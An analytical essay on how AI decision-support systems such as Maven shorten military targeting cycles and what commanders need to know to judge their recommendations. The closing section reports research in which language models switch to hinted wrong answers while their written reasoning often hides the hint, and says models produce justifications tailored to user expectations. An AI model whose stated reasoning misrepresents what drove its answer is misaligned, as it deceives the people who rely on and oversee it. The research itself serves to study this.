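# Shrinking decision time in military operations and commanders' understanding of AI recommendations

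## The decision cycle and the commander's problem

In the military decision cycle, a headquarters observes a situation, makes sense of it, chooses an action, carries it out and looks at the result, then starts again with a situation that has changed. Armed forces have long wanted to complete this cycle faster than their opponents, and over the past decade many have turned to artificial intelligence to do it. Software can now sift sensor data, nominate targets and propose plans in a fraction of the time a human staff needs. A commander still has to decide whether to act on these proposals, and a faster cycle leaves less time to find out what they are based on.

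### Boyd's loop

The best-known model of the cycle is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, developed in a series of briefings from the mid-1970s. In a dogfight, a pilot observes another aircraft, then orients by working out whose it is, what its pilot is trying to do and who has the better position. The pilot then decides on a turn and acts by flying it. The turn changes what both pilots see, and the loop begins again.

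*Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) traces Boyd's interest in speed to a competition between two prototype fighters. Energy calculations had predicted a close contest, but the YF-16 won easily. Boyd put this down to how quickly the aircraft could switch between manoeuvres. He went on to apply the idea to war in general, arguing that the side that changes faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. In a slide reproduced on the website Slightly East of New (2010), he says the slower side cannot form a mental picture that matches what it faces, and falls into confusion and disorder.

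American defence policy adopted this emphasis on speed. In 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff promised forces that would go through all four steps much more quickly than any opponent. Thirty years later Pete Hegseth wrote "speed wins" into the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself. He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a system may not behave quite as its users intend. Much of the memorandum concerns how fast the Pentagon buys and updates software rather than how fast commanders decide. But one of its seven lead projects aims to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which also concerns commanders' decisions. Not everyone in the American military shares the enthusiasm for speed. Two months later the *Modern War Journal* (2026),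 published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, carried a warning that "Speed absent judgment creates strategic risk."

Boyd would probably have agreed with the warning. Frans Osinga, who wrote the introduction to the book with Brown, notes that Boyd never drew the four-step circle common in presentations. Boyd's 1995 diagram centers on orientation, which draws on experience, cultural tradition, genetic heritage and unfolding circumstances, and shapes what people notice and which options occur to them. "Orientation is the Schwerpunkt," Boyd wrote, using a German military term for the main point of effort. Acting fast on a wrong interpretation gains nothing, and even a fast rhythm gives the opponent a pattern to read if it never varies. Boyd also expected higher headquarters to run more slowly than the units under them because they have more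 to take in.

Brown and Osinga acknowledge critics' complaint that Boyd generalised from air combat to all of war and never tested the loop as a hypothesis. The complaint is fair. The loop is useful vocabulary for discussing decisions under time pressure, but it is not evidence that the quicker side wins.

### From a sighting to a strike

When the purpose of the cycle is to attack something, soldiers call it a kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides it into six steps:

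- Find: a sensor detects something that may be a target.
- Fix: analysts confirm what it is, locate it precisely enough to strike, and estimate how long it will stay vulnerable.
- Track: sensors keep it in continuous view. If they lose it, the staff may have to go back to fixing or even finding.
- Target: the staff check the rules of engagement, the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely harm to civilians. They match aircraft and weapons to the effect they want, draw up options and obtain approval.
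- Engage: the order reaches the operator of the weapon, who carries it out.
- Assess: sensors look at the result, and the staff judge whether to strike again.

For targets known well in advance, planning usually extends 72 to 96 hours ahead. For a target that appears without warning, the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes. The target step can take longest because it includes most of the checking. The doctrine recommends running it in parallel with other steps to save time.

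*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater at the target. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. The strike took about an hour from the initial report, but that report was either wrong or already out of date.

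Much of the work in such a chain now passes through decision-support systems. A report published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes these as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions, including whom to attack and whom to detain. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), armed forces have used them since the 1970s, at first as intricate decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from large datasets, and CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that one of them, Maven Smart System, let 20 people do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes systems built on language models as proposing and refining courses of action in real time. A course of action is one worked-out option for carrying out a mission, such as using a particular aircraft and weapon against a particular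 target.

A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can itself select targets and apply force. The difference affects oversight, because the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander (Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*). Either way, people remain legally responsible. The ICRC stated in a 2025 submission to the United Nations that the duty to comply with the law falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself.

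A person makes the decision and answers for it, but *Stop Saying "AI"* places the main contribution of decision-support systems in the observe and orient phases, and Boyd thought orientation mattered most. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, go further and propose moving the human to a supervisory position above the cycle. Software would sense, orient and act at machine speed within limits that the commander sets, and a human would take back direct control at the moment of decision so that someone remains accountable for the use of force. They also want people to keep interpreting the situation. That seems hard to reconcile with software that orients faster than anyone can follow, because the commander would then be deciding on the basis of an interpretation formed by someone or something else.

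### Hawkins's argument

Thom Hawkins, who works on AI and data strategy for the US Army, described this problem in an article for the Modern War Institute in October 2023. The Army keeps a human in the loop wherever it uses autonomous systems, so the commander makes the decision. The commander forms a "human-agent team" with the agent, the AI system that supplies the analysis. Hawkins argues that as the decision cycle shortens, commanders have less time to grasp the agent's logic and feel pressure to decide on an "incomplete, inaccurate, or misinformed understanding". The danger is that the system will be just complex enough for people to give up trying to follow it and fall back on what Hawkins calls "unearned trust".

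Boyd wanted to move so fast that the enemy could no longer make sense of events. A staff that moves faster than its commander can follow risks doing the same to the commander. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a "fundamental tension" between the wish to exploit speed and the need for human control within the decision cycle.

Hawkins also describes obstacles other than time. The military will rarely pair an agent with a person expert enough to audit it, and the inner workings of some AI systems baffle even specialists. Ordinary users could not follow them "even if they had the time and propensity". The shorter decision cycle is the problem when a commander needs ten minutes to check a recommendation and has two. But if the commander could not check it in a day, having only two minutes makes little difference, and slowing down would lose tempo without making the recommendation any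 easier to check. Hawkins does not separate these two problems, and how far speed is to blame depends on which is more common in practice.

Hawkins does not define the three adjectives, but a hypothetical case can give each a distinct meaning. Suppose an agent labels a truck in a walled farmyard as a mobile rocket launcher. The commander's screen shows a picture of the truck, a score of 91 per cent and a recommendation that a drone already overhead fire one missile within eight minutes, before the truck is likely to move.

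A commander's understanding is incomplete if it is accurate but leaves out something important. For example, an AI agent might follow a truck from a launch site, lose it for eleven minutes on a wooded road, and resume the track with the nearest vehicle of the same size, without anyone telling the commander about the gap.

A commander's understanding of a recommendation is inaccurate if the commander has a false idea of how the system produced it. The 91 per cent figure measures how closely the picture resembles other pictures of launchers and takes no account of the lost track, but the commander reads it as the probability that the truck is a launcher.

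It is misinformed if the commander understands how the agent works but the agent relies on false information. For example, an informant may have reported last week that the family had left the farm, but they have since come back. Or the enemy may have parked a decoy there. Such deception is always possible in war, and *Meaningful Human Command* counts a thinking adversary among the things that distinguish military work with machines from other kinds.

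These failings differ in how easily the commander could correct them in eight minutes. One question to the staff might reveal the lost track in thirty seconds. A commander who did not learn in training what the score means is unlikely to learn it in that time. Studying the agent would not reveal that the family has returned, because finding that out requires another look at the farm.

### Four outcomes

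The commander can accept the recommendation or reject it, and the recommendation is either right or wrong.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The commander accepts | Correct acceptance: the missile destroys a launcher | Overreliance: the missile hits a farm truck |
| The commander rejects | Underreliance: the launcher gets away and fires again | Correct rejection: the farm truck comes to no harm |

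The two errors are overreliance, which means following wrong advice, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Experiments measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people follow. Researchers look for two tendencies behind these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is right or has proved reliable. Hawkins uses "automation bias" for both, but separate terms are clearer because a remedy for one may well worsen the other. A single error does not prove either tendency, since a commander can check carefully and still follow bad advice.

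Hawkins's description of the commander's choice covers three of these outcomes: the commander understands and accepts sound advice, rejects sound advice and suffers unexpected casualties, or accepts advice that turns out to be wrong. It omits the correct rejection of bad advice, which is a large part of the reason for keeping a human in the loop. A person who never catches bad advice adds delay and someone to hold responsible, but does not improve accuracy.

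A commander needs more than a readiness to say no to catch a bad recommendation. Suppose an agent makes 200 recommendations and 190 of them are right. A commander who accepts them all makes ten errors. A commander who dislikes machines and rejects 20 at random can expect to reject 19 good recommendations and one bad one. That makes 28 errors, 19 of underreliance and nine of overreliance from the bad recommendations still accepted. Some errors are more serious than others. Killing a family may be far worse than failing to hit a launcher, and a commander might gladly forgo several good strikes to prevent it. But 19 good recommendations are a lot to give up to stop one bad one, and a commander can improve that ratio only by being able to tell which recommendations are bad.

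Nobody can fill in the table at the moment of decision. The last step of the kill chain examines the results of strikes, so it produces no results for targets the commander declined. Commanders are therefore likely to learn more about the advice they took than about the advice they turned down.

### Understanding, trust and reliance

A commander's understanding of an AI recommendation, trust in the system, and reliance on its advice can vary independently, though talk of "trusting the machine" tends to mix them up. Understanding means knowing what the recommendation is based on, how reliable the system is in the present conditions, and what would make the recommendation wrong. Trust is an expectation that the system will perform as needed when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the commander does with the advice, regardless of how they feel about the system.

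*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment that asked about trust and reliance separately. Participants played the commander in a game, with one AI suggesting defensive moves and another suggesting attacks, and had 30 seconds for each decision. Afterwards they rated their trust in each AI from 1 to 5. They were also asked whether being confined to high-level planning had affected how much they relied on the AI, and whether 30 seconds was too short. Trust and reliance need separate questions because a player could rate an AI at 2 but still have followed it most of the time, having had no chance to work out anything better.

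Commanders can also trust an agent they barely understand. A commander who does not know how the agent handles a lost track may trust it because it has been right for a month, and this may even be sensible while conditions stay the same. Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. An agent that is right 95 times in 100 over open desert may do much worse among farms and woods. If it does, a commander who still expects the desert accuracy has badly calibrated trust, even though their level of trust has not changed.

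Hawkins also suggests two sources of trust. Trust in a human-agent team may develop "over time and experience". It may also depend on the commander's career, with an inexperienced leader deferring more to the agent than an experienced one would. Both claims are plausible, but Hawkins hedges each with a "may" and the article is a commentary that offers no data for either, so they are best treated as hypotheses.

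A month of easy successes could raise trust in an AI agent without making that trust better calibrated. A colonel with years of command may also have had less practice with a particular agent than a lieutenant has. Even if veterans do defer less, that helps only if the advice they reject is disproportionately wrong. Otherwise they have replaced overreliance with underreliance. Researchers have begun to test the claim about inexperienced leaders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, compares automation bias and algorithm aversion at the US Military Academy with the same tendencies in the general public.

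## How AI shortens the decision cycle and where the saved time goes

AI shortens the decision cycle, as Hawkins assumes, but it shortens some stages far more than others. There is little reason to think people have become much faster at judging whether an option is sound, so how long a commander has to think depends on how the headquarters uses the time it saves at other stages.

### What Maven speeds up

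The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US armed forces' main software for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse drone video, and the data company Palantir now leads the work on it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes its workings in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

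Drones and satellites collected more imagery than anyone could watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Maven does not speed up collection, but its software makes a first pass through such material, so more of it enters the decision cycle.

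The largest time saving probably comes from fusing information from different sensors into one picture. Analysts used to work across eight or nine systems, sometimes from printouts. Maven puts everything on a single map, which in 2024 drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, though his figures do not come from a time study. *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, estimated that analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks. By either estimate, automating the gathering of data frees most of an analyst's day.

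Computer-vision models then detect possible targets in live video and draw a yellow box around each one for an analyst to confirm. These models have not always saved time. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says the first models in Somalia checked every video frame separately, so the boxes flickered on and off and analysts soon stopped using them. Later, a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted.

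Once a user selects a target, Maven helps match a weapon to it by ranking the available aircraft and other units on factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Language models, added later, can help staff propose courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSET thinks similar tools could shorten the 72 hours American air forces take to plan a day's flights.

AI changes the approval step least. Maven passes the request up the chain of command and lets a user order the strike from the same screen, which saves clerical work. The approver still has to think the strike through, as does the lawyer who advises the commander on its consequences, a step mentioned in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. From her reporting in 2023 and 2024, Manson counted six points at which people took part in the decision loop. Computers were replacing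 people at three of these points, and people were becoming supervisors at a fourth. The commander still makes the final decision to strike, but fewer people have worked on the case before it reaches the commander.

The next cycle also starts sooner. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

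The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). She interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on Maven with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and watched one of the exercises in which they developed it. She reports that the 20 matched the performance of the 2,000, but leaves out the details because the system is in use. Readers therefore cannot tell what "performance" covered, and an exercise is also easier than a war.

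The comparison also measures labour rather than time. If 20 people produce as many targets as 2,000 did, at the same pace, the commander gains no time and the headquarters has a hundredth as many people to question those targets.

### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has tried to measure the time savings in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools for matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that ran the trials, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the staff took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action, while the software wrote ten in about eight seconds.

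Not all ten options were usable. Some contained subtle errors, such as choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Such an option can look sensible on a screen, and a reviewer will catch the error only by thinking to ask about the weather. Claude expected that a human would have to keep checking the AI's options for the foreseeable future.

Henley gives a more positive official account in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and Henley says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

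Much of the speed advantage disappears once somebody has to check the output. Suppose checking one option takes two minutes. Checking the software's ten options then takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the 16 minutes the staff needed to write three. A commander ought to check the staff's options too, which adds six minutes. The total is then 22 minutes with the staff and just over 20 with the software, so the software's lead shrinks from almost 16 minutes to about two.

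Checking all 6,000 solutions from one of those tools would take a commander 200 hours. Checking only the software's top three would take six minutes, but the commander would then be trusting the software to have ranked the good options highest. Staff who wrote three options by hand can explain what they assumed and which ideas they rejected, which makes their work quicker to check.

A commander would most like to know how long crews took with the tools, including the time spent checking. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without software, but Henley does not give that total.

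In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to fuller plans, such as those for an airstrike or for protecting a disabled ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. Software took less than a minute, and the "best in machine-class" solutions reached 97 per cent.

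The 97 per cent is the score of one company's tool, the best of six, and the Air Force compared it with a typical human result. Henley gives no average for the tools and no figure for the worst, though a commander in a war has to use whichever tool the headquarters bought. Picking the top scorer after the test also overstates its ability, because some of its lead may be luck.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The winning company had standardised the data in the briefing material and translated the written guidance so that its software could process them. The human participants received the same 20 or so pages and had to remember them. The organisers also deliberately put them under stress, in a scenario outside their normal training. One participant was an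 enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants' score of 48 per cent is probably well below what an experienced staff would manage on a familiar problem.

The DASH-3 simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organisers simulated its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The trial was therefore a weak test of whether the tools would still make the kind of mistake they made about cloud in DASH-2.

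The Air Force was evaluating its own work. The team developing its battle-management system led both trials, the service's research laboratory was a partner, and its public affairs staff wrote up the results. Neither of Henley's articles gives the number of crews or explains how the judges decided whether an option was viable. Ohlund acknowledged to Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a unit can carry out. The speed figures are easy to believe, since computers are good at running through combinations of aircraft and weapons, but the quality figures need a published method before anyone relies on them.

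### How long a reviewer has

A simple formula gives the average time left for checking:

**review time per decision = reviewers × time available ÷ decisions**

On 28 February 2026 the United States went to war with Iran, and its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person approving 1,000 targets in that time would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people dividing the targets among themselves would have had about 29 minutes for each.

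The result is very different at other rates. US forces later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. Probasco describes Army leaders' goal of making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in one hour. Baker calculated that this would allow 3.6 seconds per decision, or 72 seconds if a team of 20 divided the decisions among themselves.

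| Rate | One reviewer | 20 reviewers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 400 targets in 24 hours | 3.6 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in 24 hours | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions in one hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

These are upper limits, because they assume that reviewers never sleep, eat or talk to each other. If 20 people work 12 hours each, the time per target falls from 29 minutes to 14. Extra reviewers also add time only at the stage where they work. If there are 20 analysts but one lawyer must see every target, the lawyer still has 86 seconds for each.

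The averages understate how much time a team could spend on harder decisions. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions includes targets that soldiers dismiss, some of which need only a glance. If a team of 20 dismissed 900 targets in ten seconds each, its members could spend more than ten minutes on each of the remaining 100. Ten seconds may not be enough to dismiss a target safely, but a sensible team would still spend more time on some cases than others.

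Treating the strike rate as a record of review time would be a bigger mistake. The calculation doesn't show that anyone at Central Command approved a target in 86 seconds. Staff may have studied a target for weeks the year before and needed only a final look on the day of the strike.

Much of the first day's target list seems to have been ready in advance. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets. He spoke of "hundreds of pre-planned targets", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). CSIS adds that US forces were working from Central Command's long-standing target list. Neither source gives the exact share of targets prepared in advance, so the number that staff developed from scratch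 that day is unknown.

The later slowdown supports the same conclusion. Crews needed rest and aircraft needed maintenance, but CSIS also thinks the original list was running out. New targets took time because the staff had to identify and confirm them and plan each attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. Israel's 2024 campaign in Lebanon followed a similar pattern. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, notes that the Israeli military announced strikes on 1,600 Hezbollah targets in the first 24 hours and only 280 later that week.

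This also weakens the first-day total as a measure of AI's contribution. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Manson told Hendrix that hitting 1,000 targets "doesn't have to be because of AI". Aircraft, missiles and a target list that planners had built over years would account for a good part of the total. Maven may have helped to build that list, in which case some of its contribution came long before the war.

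Early preparation gives the staff time to think, but its results go out of date. When US forces hit a school in Minab on the first day, outdated intelligence apparently still marked it as part of a military base. Even after months of planning, the staff needs a short check just before the strike to confirm that the building is still what the file describes.

### More judgment or more targets

Baker sums up Project Maven's original promise as letting the machine watch so that the analyst could think. CSIS similarly argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". For example, an analyst who handles ten targets in a ten-hour shift, and divides the time as Cukor remembers, spends 18 minutes in all on analysis, or less than two minutes per target. If software did all the gathering, the same analyst could spend an hour analyzing each target.

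Baker argues that headquarters use the saved time to make more decisions instead. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, takes a similar view. He told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the time operators have to review them is "exceedingly small". He offers no measurements, though, and his claim about review time needs them.

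Up to a point, an analyst can handle more targets and still give each one more thought. If the load rises tenfold, from ten targets to 100, each target still gets six minutes, over three times as much as before. At about a 33-fold increase, the time per target is back to what it was. Manson's book quotes an unnamed official who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Together those make a fiftyfold gain, or 500 targets a shift, which leaves the analyst 72 seconds for each, less than when using printouts.

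That calculation relies on Cukor's memory and an anonymous official's estimate, and it assumes that software removes the gathering completely. Also, at the later pace of 300 to 500 strikes a day, the US was hitting at most a tenth of the 5,000 targets that Maven could reportedly process. At that pace, a headquarters with 20 reviewers would have had time to review each strike properly if it chose to.

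A headquarters can also use the saved time to manage with fewer staff, as the 18th Airborne Corps's figures suggest, or to strike earlier. When a rocket launcher is about to drive away, a commander may reasonably use every saved minute to hit it before it leaves.

Baker has the stronger argument about what the military wants. The Army set a goal in decisions per hour. According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting. After DASH-2, Ohlund looked forward to commanders running several kill chains at once. None of these aims includes a minimum time for review, and an organisation that measures the number of targets but not the time spent considering them will probably end up with more targets.

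Extra time for review may be worthwhile. Baker cites Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre that ran urgent strikes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers in charge of shifts stopped to reconsider the risks before approving a strike, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage. The British also worked under tighter rules of engagement, which may partly explain this record.

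Baker also doubts that all the time staff used to spend working through conflicting reports was wasted. An analyst who assembles a picture by hand learns which sources disagree. Someone who receives a finished map may have more time to think but know less about what to question. If so, even a headquarters that gives all the saved time to its reviewers may lose some understanding.

Better records could settle much of the dispute. They would show how many minutes a reviewer spends on each target before and after a headquarters adopts the software, and how many targets and reviewers there are. Staff are spending the saved time on judgment if collation time falls and review time per target rises, and on handling more targets if the number of targets rises while review time per target stays flat or falls. Manson told Hendrix that the military would have to disclose how long it takes over each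 decision and how many sources it uses to check each target. The data may well exist, since people have told her that the system tags every piece of information.

Review times alone would not be enough, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. Comparing review times with the number of mistaken strikes would show whether the extra minutes did any good. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars of Maven's early use in Somalia, comes closest so far, and it found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians. That is only weak evidence against the promise of better judgment, because the models first sent to Somalia flickered so badly that analysts stopped using them.

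## What a commander must know to understand a recommendation

How much a commander can do in a two-minute review depends on what the commander already knows. Much of what a commander needs to understand about an AI recommendation does not depend on the particular target, so the commander can learn it weeks earlier and use the two minutes for whatever is new.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* expects a human-AI team to outperform people or software alone only if the people can, among other things, understand and predict what the system will do. Prediction is a good test of understanding, because a commander who can say beforehand where a system is likely to go wrong understands it in the way that matters, even without knowing any of its mathematics.

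### Five questions

To understand a recommendation, a commander needs answers to five questions. No single person has all the answers, and some don't exist until the operation has begun.

| Question | Who can answer it | What they can learn beforehand | What they can learn only during the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data did the agent use, and how old are they? | Intelligence staff | Its usual sources, and how often people update them | The age of the records on this target |
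| How often is it right in these conditions? | Testers, and units that keep records | Accuracy by terrain, weather and type of target | Which conditions apply today |
| What is it set to optimise? | Developers, and the staff who configure it | Nearly everything | Late changes to the settings |
| Which alternatives did it drop? | Developers, and the operator if the software keeps a log | Options it can never produce | Options it ruled out this time |
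| What would change its answer? | Testers, and the operator if the software allows a rerun | Which inputs usually matter most | Which inputs matter in this case |

In the earlier example, an agent labels a truck in a farmyard a rocket launcher, with a score of 91 per cent. A commander should be able to read the age of the records about the farm in seconds, if the software displays it. That age can matter a great deal. At Minab, according to Air Force Times, satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring naval base by 2016. A record that still placed the building inside the base in 2026 was about ten years out of date.

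A recent record can still be false, and software that summarises reports may not catch the error. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that four language models gave a source about as much weight when its statistics were impossible as when they were valid. The models were swayed by how methodical the source sounded, and switching on step-by-step reasoning did not fix this. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) adds that one busy sensor can dominate the data from an area, so that both people and software rely on it too heavily.

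The commander also needs to know what criteria the software uses to rank its options. Suppose Maven ranked aircraft only by distance, fuel and time to strike. It would rank an aircraft six minutes away above one eleven minutes away, even if the closer aircraft carried a bomb large enough to bring down the farmhouse and the other carried a smaller one. The software would be working correctly, but a commander who knew that it favored speed would ask what bomb each aircraft carried.

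For larger decisions, the staff have to settle the aim before they consult software. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines an adversary declaring a three-day exclusion zone around an island chain. Whether to enter it depends on how much risk of escalation the president will accept and what message allies should receive. An AI agent asked only for the best course of action may return one that is technically sound but reflects the assumptions of a single military service.

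Some alternatives never appear because the software cannot produce them. A tool that pairs weapons with targets will not suggest sending someone to look at the farm, or waiting until the truck reaches an open road. Developers can list such limits in advance. The software rules out other options in a particular case, and only a log of that run would show which ones and why. The reason matters because an option rejected for lack of fuel becomes available again when a tanker arrives. A log could also reveal options that the software should have ruled out but didn't, such as the infrared weapons that DASH-2's tools proposed without allowing for cloud.

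Finally, suppose the score of 91 would fall to 55 without the track from the launch site. A commander who knew that would ask about the track first and learn of the eleven-minute gap. Testers can find out which inputs usually affect the score most by rerunning old cases with one input missing, but they can't learn from reruns what the enemy will do. Probasco and colleagues compare this to flipping a coin, where enough flips establish that heads comes up half the time but don't make the next flip any easier to predict.

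### How often Maven is right

Accuracy is the clearest example of something a staff can learn in advance. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in March 2026, Maven made correct identifications about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. A headquarters could print those numbers on a card, with an instruction to find a second source whenever visibility is poor, so that the commander would only have to check the weather during an operation.

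The card would still omit how often the software mislabels other vehicles as launchers, which the commander needs to know. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are on the roads and ten are launchers. If the software finds 60 per cent of the launchers, it labels six correctly. If it also mislabels 1 per cent of the other 990 vehicles, it adds about ten false launchers, so only six of its 16 launcher labels, or 38 per cent, are correct. In fog, it might find three launchers and still mislabel ten other vehicles, and only 23 per cent of its launcher labels would be correct. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but when targets are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false detections than correct ones.

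Accuracy figures also go out of date when an army moves to a new theatre. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent because the software could not recognise objects in snow or distinguish working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, she says the Maven team gathered new satellite images and had its contractors retrain the models, sometimes overnight. Scores recovered, but that took time, and a commander can least accept delay in the opening days of a war. A commander entering a new theatre may most need to know that nobody has tested the software there.

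A confidence score is useful to a commander only after someone has checked it against results. About 90 of every 100 labels with a score of 90 should be right. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force said that an experimental targeting tool was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. He blamed the training data.

Newer accuracy figures are scarce. CSIS says Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no accuracy figure. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has developed Maven's vision models, lists improving them "to meet or exceed human detection" among its successes, but does not make clear whether they have reached that level. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, a representative of the programme judged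 its year by the models' speed, reporting an 80 per cent improvement in latency. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

The software has had more training since 2024, so the 2024 figures probably understate what it can do now. The human figure is also somewhat uncertain. Manson says the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it lacked a human baseline. Commanders may have better numbers on classified networks. If they don't, they lack the most easily prepared part of what they need to understand a recommendation.

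Even a perfect detector would give a commander only part of the information needed, because detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it. Shabibi describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in which Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, a claim the US military rejected.

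### Why the agent's own reasons are unreliable

A commander can see the reasons for an old decision tree's recommendation, because the software can print the rules it applied. But a modern neural network computes its recommendation from millions or billions of learned numbers, few of which correspond to anything an officer would call a reason.

Developers can add an explanation afterwards, but it may not match the calculation behind the recommendation. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) compares such explanations to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents, a story that satisfies the listener but has little to do with what happened. An explanation of this kind leaves the commander worse off than no explanation. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models produce justifications to fit what users expect, and that research has found people more willing to accept wrong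 recommendations when such justifications come with them.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a better way to understand their recommendations. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested how far that text can be trusted. He gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it or that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint.

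A separate language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in about 70 per cent of cases, ranging from 40 per cent for the worst model to 90 per cent for the best. When the hint concerned an earlier answer, the rate was only 36 per cent.

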